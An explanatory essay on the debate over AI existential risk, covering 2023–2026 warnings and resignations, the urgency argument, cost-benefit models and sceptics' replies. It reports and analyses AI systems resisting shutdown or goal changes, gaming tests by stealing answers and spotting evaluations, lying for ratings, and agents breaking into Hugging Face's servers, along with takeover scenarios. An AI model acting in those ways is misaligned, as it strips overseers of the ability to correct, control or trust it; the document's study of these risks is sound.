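# Does existential risk from AI deserve priority? The expert disagreement and the charges of hype and Luddism

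## What is in dispute and how the dispute arose

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. Some people who build the most capable AI systems think this risk is large enough that reducing it should rank with preventing nuclear war. Other researchers think the risk is remote or imaginary, and many critics of the industry think talk about it mainly helps the companies that sell AI. The worry is as old as the computer, and it has been front-page news twice in recent years, in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026.

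### The terms

Existential risk includes extinction, but also futures in which people survive and permanently lose control over what happens to them. Joe Benton, who in August 2026 left the safety team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was referring to this kind of future when he wrote that humanity "could be permanently disempowered" by systems built in the next few years. Hindustan Times quoted the remark in *'We may not survive this'*.

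Many of the feared scenarios involve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an overview for the Associated Press, Veiga (2026) sorts the scenarios into two kinds. In the first, a self-improving superintelligence ends up controlling people. In the second, a hostile state or criminal group uses AI to cause the catastrophe, for instance by creating a deadly disease.

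Misalignment matters mainly in scenarios where AI escapes control. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. It can be misaligned without malice or consciousness. For example, developers might reward a system for high test scores, and it might learn to break into the computer that holds the answers.

Recursive self-improvement is a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. People who fear it expect the loop to run faster than humans can check its results, so that a misaligned system could become very powerful before anyone noticed the fault. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could continue into such a loop, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

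"P(doom)" is slang for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People often give the number without a date or a definition, which makes it hard to interpret. If the risk is spread evenly, a 10% chance within ten years is about 1% a year, while a 10% chance within a century is about 0.1% a year. Some people also use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include permanent loss of control.

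### Four questions that run together

Arguments about AI and extinction usually mix four questions:

- Does the risk exist at all?
- How large is it, and how near?
- Would effort now reduce it?
- Does public attention to it do good or harm?

Agreeing that the risk exists does not settle the other questions. Someone who thinks superintelligence could end humanity might also think that it is a century away, or that nothing anyone does today would help. Giving the risk priority means devoting a large share of scarce attention, money, research effort and law to it. That requires a favourable answer to all four questions, or at least a probability high enough to outweigh doubts about what effort can achieve.

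A person can also accept the danger and object to the publicity. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, comes close to this position. When Meta's AI chief warned in November 2026 that humans could lose control of superintelligence, Fithian agreed with "the thrust" of the warning. But he complained, as Common Dreams reported, that public discussion had followed the AI industry's lead for too long, and said that democratic government should set the agenda instead. Fithian wants more action against the risk, so he does not reject all attention to it. But someone who shares his premises could go further and conclude, even while thinking the risk is large, that company warnings do net harm because they let the people who cause the problem define both it and the remedy.

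It is also easy to mistake evidence about motives for evidence about the risk itself. A company's plan to sell shares is evidence about why its executives talk about extinction, but it has little bearing on whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

### From Bostrom's book to the lull

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and less than a decade later the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives, as Veiga recounts. The strongest influence on the modern debate was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford. Bostrom argued that an AI could be extremely capable and still have almost any goal, and that a system with a badly chosen goal would have reason to resist correction. The book brought the subject from internet forums and a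 few small institutes to scientists and technology executives. When they issued public warnings in 2015, a Washington think tank mocked them with a "Luddite Award."

The debate reached a different audience after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Elon Musk was an early signatory, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no major laboratory paused.

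Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement holds that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then an academic at Cambridge, had proposed the format because a single sentence could win broader agreement than a long letter. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computer science's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed it, as did more than 100 professors of AI. The heads of the three leading laboratories also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

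The sentence asserts that the risk exists and deserves priority, but it gives no probability or date, so people who wanted to halt AI development could sign it alongside people who were racing to lead it. Critics immediately said that the executives who signed it might want publicity or favourable regulation, and that scientists should address harms already known. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once.

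After that the subject faded, at least from general conversation. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, the introduction to an interview published in March 2026, describes a public that had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. This is the interviewer's impression rather than a count of news stories. Researchers kept discussing the subject. The interviewee, Nate Soares, had published a book with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2025 whose title states its argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

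### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a vast body of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that AI's own developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before 2030 or so. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces the posts at length. Coxon wanted American laboratories to agree on a slower pace, and he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of more than 150 million views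 of his announcement within two days.

Coxon tried to answer the charge of hype in advance by saying, "This is not a marketing stunt." Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. By leaving when he did, he gave up a direct stake in the company's valuation, which is decent evidence that he is sincere but not that he is right.

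His claim was also narrower than many of the headlines. He told CNN that there is no risk of extinction from current models, which "are not intelligent enough to outsmart us" to that degree, as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), replied within minutes. He wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, which was his own estimate and not a company position. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Like Coxon, he called the risk from present models low.

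Some of the coverage confused who had said what and who had left. Hubinger had not resigned. Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, a Wall Street Journal text from the same week, describes him as a current employee. Veiga credits the 10% figure to Coxon, though it comes from Hubinger's post, and mentions two former Anthropic safety researchers. The second is probably Benton. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reports that Benton explained his departure on 11 September and was about to join METR, which tests AI systems independently.

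Other insiders backed Coxon. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

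Hinton, by then also a Nobel laureate, had already estimated a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. That autumn, according to Common Dreams, he warned that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Hubinger's similar figure covers ten years, but people often quote Hinton's range without a time frame.

The warning also met doubt from the start. Constantin reported that a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked, and also that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approached their stock-market listings. International Business Times reported her remarks in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

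On Saturday 12 September the head of Anthropic joined in with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access close to that of employees, that laboratories in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that there eventually be some international coordination that included China. Anthropic immediately committed itself to having the evaluators. Amodei said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree.

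The industry split along different lines than in 2023. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported Amodei, and Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, while the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. President Trump said "Whoever wins AI wins" and played down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Alberto discusses this reaction alongside Trump's in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

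Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a different objection. He agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf saw no reason to let the industry regulate itself.

### October to early December 2026

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent systems and to pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. More staff also left the laboratories, though not all of them left because they feared extinction. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest at the company's safety culture, but he is "not even that worried about existential risk", according to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He fits neither camp well, since he is an insider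 who thinks the companies are reckless for reasons other than existential risk.

On 21 November protesters held a March Against AI Extinction in London. The same day a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Mathematicians were still checking the proof two days later (Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*), although some coverage already treated it as settled.

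The claim prompted Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, to publish a long statement on 22 November. "Superintelligence is arriving", he wrote. He thought AI was already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacked only specialised know-how and experimentation. He found it hard to imagine humans keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and he rejected any "handover" of society to AI, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He also criticised as lazy the common industry view that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task left is to make it safe. The next day, in a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had asked all laboratories to devote most of their computing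 power to serving customers rather than to self-improvement.

Wang did not say that Meta would stop or slow down, and Fithian complained about this. Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari took the statement as grounds for a pause and a ban. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein drew the opposite conclusion, writing, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming". She said the danger lay with the "technofascists" who control the technology.

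### The positions

By early December 2026 the main positions were these:

- Many safety researchers, and some heads of AI companies, hold that people could lose control of AI within years and that preventing this should be among the world's first concerns.
- Technical sceptics hold that superintelligence is impossible or far off, or that people could control it.
- Some critics of the industry hold that extinction warnings advertise the product and invite rules that suit the largest companies.
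- Others see in the fear an old religious or fictional story about the end of the world, retold in technical language.
- Those who favour rapid development call the warnings Luddism, and say that delay would cost cures and growth or hand the lead to China.
- Present-day Luddites accept the name and object to what employers and owners do with the machines now.
- Defenders of the distraction argument hold that talk of future extinction takes attention and resources away from people whom AI already harms.
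- Hendrycks and others who signed the 2023 statement hold that governments can deal with present harms and extinction risk together.

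## The case for treating existential risk from AI as urgent

People who want existential risk from AI near the top of the world's agenda mostly rely on the same argument, although they disagree about how strong a conclusion it supports. In their terms, it goes like this:

1. AI capabilities are rising fast, and no known obstacle will halt the rise at the human level.
2. Nobody has a method that reliably gives a highly capable system the aims its makers want.
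3. A highly capable system with other aims would have reasons to acquire resources, keep them and resist correction.
4. Institutions lag behind the technology, as their handling of harms already visible shows.
5. Safeguards take years to build, and humanity could not learn from a failure that it did not survive.

People who hold this view conclude that serious work on safeguards has to begin before anyone can be sure the danger is near. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) defend all five premises in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a short paper that *Science* published in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

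### Rising capabilities and unreliable aims

Programs already beat people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold. Software also runs faster than a brain, and a company can copy it by the million. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, companies were tripling their investment in training the most advanced models each year. Chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective annually, and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates give a roughly tenfold yearly increase in the effective computing power behind a leading model (3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5).

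More computing power does not always bring a matching gain in ability. Bengio also chairs a larger and more cautious review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities as "jagged", with systems reaching gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but having trouble counting the objects in a picture. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically because AI speeds up AI research. The argument for urgency requires only a real chance that progress will not stall.

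The premise about aims follows from how developers build these systems. They adjust the strengths of connections in a network until its outputs score well, rather than writing an aim into it as an instruction. Bengio and colleagues point to two ways this can go wrong. First, the score usually leaves out part of what the developers want, as with the system that steals the answers to its test. Second, training never covers every situation. A sales assistant trained only on cases where honesty got good customer ratings may look honest during training, then start lying the first time a lie would get a higher rating.

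The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) survey this literature in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They use the field's terms for these problems, outer alignment (specifying the right goal) and inner alignment (getting the system to adopt it). They add that people do not know their own goals exactly and pursue proxies such as income per head, which become worse guides to what people want the harder anyone optimises for them.

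Testing before release, the natural remedy, may show only how a system behaves when it can tell it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

How well the evidence supports this premise is a separate question. Bengio and colleagues call alignment an open problem on which researchers have done comparatively little work, and say they do not know whether technical work can solve it in time. Growiec and Prettner go further and report a "consensus" that today's main method, training on human feedback, will not work for AI that surpasses people, but they cite only two authors for this. Hubinger's admission in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence is better evidence, since he leads that work, but it shows only that the problem is unsolved, not that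 it is unusually hard.

### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

The argument that a misaligned system would be dangerous, rather than just useless, depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones. Bostrom made this idea a central part of *Superintelligence*.

Three hypothetical AI systems are all very good at planning. One aims to cure malaria, another to maximise the return on a pension fund, and the third to make as many paperclips as possible (Bostrom's example). None of them values survival for its own sake, but the malaria system can work out that it will cure nobody if its operators switch it off, and the other two can reason the same way about returns and paperclips. All three would get further with more computing power, money and electricity. Each also has a reason to stop its operators from changing its goal,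 because a system that no longer has the goal of making paperclips will make fewer of them. Growiec and Prettner list the shared intermediate goals as self-preservation (including preservation of the goal itself), resources, efficiency, and curiosity or better technology.

People could then die even without the system being hostile to them. Energy and raw materials are finite, and the paperclip maker has a use for all of them. In the economists' model, the system spends everything on a good it values and nothing on the goods that keep people alive.

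Bengio and colleagues write that such a system could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers worldwide, as computer worms already do. They also describe how people could lose control without any plotting by AI. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies that insist on checking its decisions may lose to rivals that do not, so institutions could gradually hand over control to it.

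Popular accounts of instrumental convergence tend to leave out its limits. It applies most clearly to open-ended goals, where more resources always help. A system asked only for tomorrow's weather forecast has little reason to seize more resources. Critics also question whether AI systems would have goals in the sense the argument requires. Even a system with a reason to resist human control may be unable to do so. The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It judges that current systems lack the capabilities for this, though they are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Its evidence ends in December 2025, so it does not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

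In January 2025, Russell asked an audience of economists, "How do we have power over entities more powerful than us, forever?" The Stanford economist Jones (2025) quotes the question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes designing machines to remain uncertain about what people want, because that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to let people correct it.

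### Slow institutions and the lack of a second try

Algorithms already discriminate and AI is already used to make misinformation, and Bengio and colleagues take the response to these harms as a sign of what to expect. Existing rules were often voluntary and left out military systems, and only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. The response had changed somewhat by 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, 12 companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, and a few jurisdictions were turning some of these practices into law. Most of the measures were still voluntary.

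There is also some evidence that AI companies are poorly prepared for extreme risks in particular. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) of the French Center for AI Safety reproduce the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 grades for AI companies. No company scored above a D for its existential safety planning. The institute is hardly neutral, since it organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but the low grades are consistent with what Hubinger said about his own employer.

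Governments that have been slow to address present harms might still act quickly against a threat of extinction. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Societies can react on a huge scale once people are dying, so the urgency argument depends heavily on its last premise, that by then it would be too late.

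Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophic risks from existential ones. They call a risk catastrophic when it affects around a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. After an existential catastrophe, nobody would be able to apply the lessons learned from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with the phrase "first critical try". In Growiec and Prettner's account of it, engineers can correct their mistakes as long as people remain in charge. Once a system controls critical decisions, it will not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it, so alignment has to work the first time it matters. Success with weaker systems is limited evidence, because those systems never had the opportunity to take over. This reasoning assumes that people would lose control fairly suddenly. If they lost it gradually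 over many years, they could learn from a series of partial failures, although each failure might also leave them with less power to act on what they learned.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave societies exposed. Bengio and colleagues try to resolve this with requirements that take effect when AI reaches specified capabilities and relax if progress slows. A government can pass such a rule without knowing when, or whether, superintelligence will arrive. Bengio and colleagues would also make developers prove that their plans keep risks acceptable, and have governments ready to license or halt the most powerful systems. The group asks big technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and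 ethical use.

### From insurable risk to near-certain death

Holders can accept every premise in outline and still end up far apart. Growiec and Prettner show how this happens by splitting the probability of catastrophe into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI will, within some period, become able to do all economically valuable work better than people. p₂ is the chance that such AI, if it arrives, takes over the main decisions, and p₃ is the chance that a system that has taken over is misaligned from the start. p₄ is the chance that a system's goals start out good but later go wrong and cannot then be corrected.

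| Illustration | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% |
| "Radically Agnostic" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| "Nothing Ever Changes" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% |

The economists chose the inputs as illustrations, including those in the row named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The agnostic row is less neutral than it looks, because its result depends on the number of steps. Adding another step, such as a 50% chance that people fail to regain control, would halve the result without any new evidence about AI.

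At the moderate end, the risk is like that of a fire, unlikely but worth insuring against. Jones mainly assumes a 1% chance over about a decade, which he considers conservative. The Science paper gives no probability, but says that AI "may" escape control and that a responsible path exists. Russell thinks the usual practice of giving machines fixed objectives is a mistake, and that a better design could remove the danger.

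Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They consider this the expected outcome rather than bad luck, so they call for an international halt. The size of the risk affects the remedy. Spending a third of the research budget on safety could provide a lot of protection if safety research has a decent chance of working. If it has almost no chance in the time available, only stopping would lower the probability of extinction much.

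### From a risk to a priority

If there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, the expected loss is about 80 million deaths (0.01 × about 8 billion people alive today). This is an average over possible outcomes, not a forecast, since in this example either everyone dies or nobody does. A large expected loss does not by itself make something a priority.

The 80 million is also not the value of doing something. That value is the whole loss multiplied by how much the action lowers its probability:

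expected lives saved = 8 billion × fall in probability

A programme that cuts the risk from 1% to 0.9% saves 8 million lives in expectation, while one that cuts it only to 0.999% saves 80,000. However great the risk, a programme that doesn't reduce it saves no lives, and one that increases it, perhaps by letting a more careless developer take the lead, leads to more deaths in expectation.

Now suppose the same money could certainly save 100,000 people from disease. The AI programme does better if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. Much of the argument's appeal comes from how low that threshold looks. But nobody can measure a change of 1 in 80,000 in a probability that is itself an informed guess, so any claim to meet the threshold rests on judgement about whether a particular policy or line of research works.

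### Price's low bar

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher and former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks much of the public argument goes wrong before it reaches any such calculation. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the booster seals, had warned that cold could make the seals fail. The day before the launch, they argued for hours for a delay. NASA officials reacted with open disdain, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed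 put the risk closer to 1 in 100.

With 8 billion lives at stake, Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. He argues that someone who wants to set the risk aside therefore needs to be extremely confident, while someone who wants it taken seriously does not. Emergency departments similarly admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home one who is could kill him.

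Price was responding to a 2023 Nature editorial that called talk of existential risk "fearmongering". He argues that Nature could not have had the expertise to dismiss the worried scientists with the certainty that the stakes require, though he does not claim that those scientists are right.

The principle is a good argument against dismissing the risk, but it gives less guidance on how to respond. Taking a risk seriously might mean a research programme, a licensing law or a worldwide ban, and Price does not choose between them. The asymmetry also weakens if caution carries catastrophic risks. For example, caution might delay or prevent an advanced AI that could design vaccines to stop a pandemic. Growiec and Prettner reply that the same AI could design pathogens. They add that the risks AI might remove appear to be several orders of magnitude smaller than the risk it would bring. The second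 reply persuades only readers who already accept a high estimate of the AI risk.

### How much spending is justified

Jones tries to quantify the priority that existential risk from AI deserves, using the methods governments apply to road safety and pollution. US agencies value preventing the death of an average person at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per capita. Spread over 10 to 20 years, this is 5–10% of income each year, without accounting for how effective the spending would be.

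His model adds that allowance. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. Spending this much to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point is optimal in the model because of the high value placed on life.

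Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing them from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in another third. The zeros came from runs where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline, the best level falls to zero if spending is one-fifth as effective, or if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

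So the estimate supports spending much more on AI safety than the world does now, but only if spending reduces risk at roughly the assumed rate. Jones chose that rate because it seemed plausible, and he had no data on what safety research achieves. He also assumes that AI will be developed. In earlier work, he asked whether to develop it at all and found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives.

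Growiec and Prettner similarly ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for an AI-driven boom. In their preferred case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner refuses if the chance of immediate extinction exceeds 0.28%. This limit is far below the probabilities that many AI researchers give, but it depends on how much extra wealth is worth. At the limit, the chance of survival multiplied by the value of a future with the boom equals the value of a future without it, so a limit of 0.28% means that decades of 30% growth make the future only about 0.28% better. The economists assume that additional consumption adds less and less to well-being, up to a ceiling, and in their model present-day consumption already brings people close to it. Lowering the risk-aversion parameter from 1.5 to 1 removes the ceiling and raises the tolerable risk to 45%. They cite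 evidence for values above 1, but it concerns individuals' attitudes to their own income, and they admit that applying it to human survival is uncharted territory.

They go too far in claiming that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk even on the low estimate of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic. That calculation assumes that an AI takeover has already happened and puts the chance of eventual doom at about 2%. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, a takeover is itself very unlikely, so the overall risk is about 0.01%, some 200 times smaller.

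### Tiny and invented probabilities

If a tiny probability of a big enough disaster can justify action, anyone can justify any demand by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", a name Yudkowsky himself coined. In the example, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think his story is, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

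The objection is most damaging to arguments that count everyone who might ever live. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 8 billion lives amounts to eight expected deaths. If the loss includes 100 trillion future people, the same chance amounts to 100,000, and almost any precaution seems worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley accept a version of this criticism in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to the far future. They note that one prominent longtermist argument would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on that argument and do not need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favours spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones likewise gives future generations no weight in the main results.

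Price replies more directly that the objection is reasonable in general but does not apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". Hubinger's figure was more than 10% within a decade, and Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain. People who hold such views are asking for roughly the precautions a passenger would want on hearing that one plane in ten crashes.

That answers the objection that the probabilities are tiny, but not the objection that they are invented. A person can say 10% as easily as 0.001%, and there are no past superintelligences to check either number against. Price replies that AI risk differs from other risks only in degree. The Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers have to use rough estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. But the difference in degree is large, because those engineers had designed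 the system whose failure they predicted, and nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

The size of the possible error also matters, since in Jones's model a tenfold error in the guess is the difference between spending 15.8% of GDP and spending nothing. Those who consider the risk urgent can reply that uncertainty is no reason to assume the low figure. Someone who gives even odds to a risk of 0.1% and a risk of 10% should act as if the risk were about 5%, because the higher figure dominates the average. To justify ignoring the danger, a sceptic would have to be confident that the high estimates are wrong, which is Price's point about the burden of proof. But averaging also gives the most influence to whoever names the biggest number. A 10% estimate deserves half the weight only if there is good reason to believe it, and for now that reason has to come mainly from the premises about what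 a superintelligence would want and whether anyone could correct it.

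## The case that extinction by AI is implausible or remote

Several well-known scientists reject those premises on technical and practical grounds, whatever they think of the motives behind the warnings. They include Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard; Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models; and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

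People who consider extinction by AI implausible disagree about how capable AI already is. Marcus thinks today's systems fall well short of human intelligence, while Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence. That doesn't make Kaplan more worried. In Mounk's interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he compares extinction by AI to an alien landing, which nobody plans for even though it can't be ruled out.

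Their objections lower different terms in Growiec and Prettner's formula. Doubts about language models lower the chance that superhuman AI arrives within a given period, and doubts about takeover lower the chance that it ends up in charge. Because the formula multiplies these chances, halving both turns the economists' "agnostic" 19% into a little under 5%. That is still almost five times the risk that Jones used to justify spending a large share of GDP, so anyone who wants to dismiss the danger altogether needs at least one objection that is close to decisive.

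### Intelligence and power

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate about AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and gave his arguments in writing instead. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the paperclip maker that uses human bodies as raw material.

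Pinker's first argument is that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. For example, a machine that thought a thousand times faster than a pharmacologist would still have to wait to find out whether a new drug damages the liver. Pinker thinks the people who fear superintelligence instead treat intelligence as a quantity of power, on a scale that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. The commentator Richard Hanania had earlier argued that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, which led to an email exchange that he published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*.

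Alexander replied within days that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that its successors will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He compared Pinker's argument to a 2017 spoof paper that claimed to prove machines can never be larger than humans, on the grounds that size has many dimensions and a snake, for example, is long but not tall. A cruise ship is bigger than a person even though size has many dimensions.

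Alexander also cited psychologists' finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers' reports of similar patterns in rats and primates. For AI, he cited work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in systems' benchmark scores. This is good evidence against the idea that "more intelligent" is too vague to apply to machines, but weaker evidence for one underlying faculty. Developers train these systems on similar text and mainly vary the scale, so the common factor could partly reflect how much computing power each developer used.

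Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason why it should do so just short of human ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, agrees. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) cites the board game Go, where within a year programs went from never beating the weakest human professional to never losing to the strongest, which shows that human ability is not a natural ceiling. However, Go has fixed and fully known rules, so a program can practise against itself millions of times, and Pinker complains that most of the world does not work like that.

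The point about experiments still holds despite Alexander's comparison with the cruise ship, but the need for experiments protects people against some dangers more than others. A superintelligence would probably need slow laboratory work to make new medicines or materials. It would need much less of this work to find flaws in software, write better AI programs or try out thousands of ways of persuading people online, and it could pay people to run experiments it could not run itself. It would also need to know only enough to outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it.

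In his letter, Pinker also argues that the doom scenarios rest on a confusion between intelligence and a desire to dominate, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*. Evolution gave many animals a drive for dominance, but engineers have no reason to build one into a machine. This is a fair answer to the fear, familiar from films, that robots will resent humans. It does not answer the argument from instrumental convergence, in which the malaria-curing system resists shutdown only because it cannot cure anyone while it is off.

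Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to understand that its makers did not want to be turned into paperclips. But a machine could understand what its makers want and still not act on it, just as a con artist usually understands what his victim wants.

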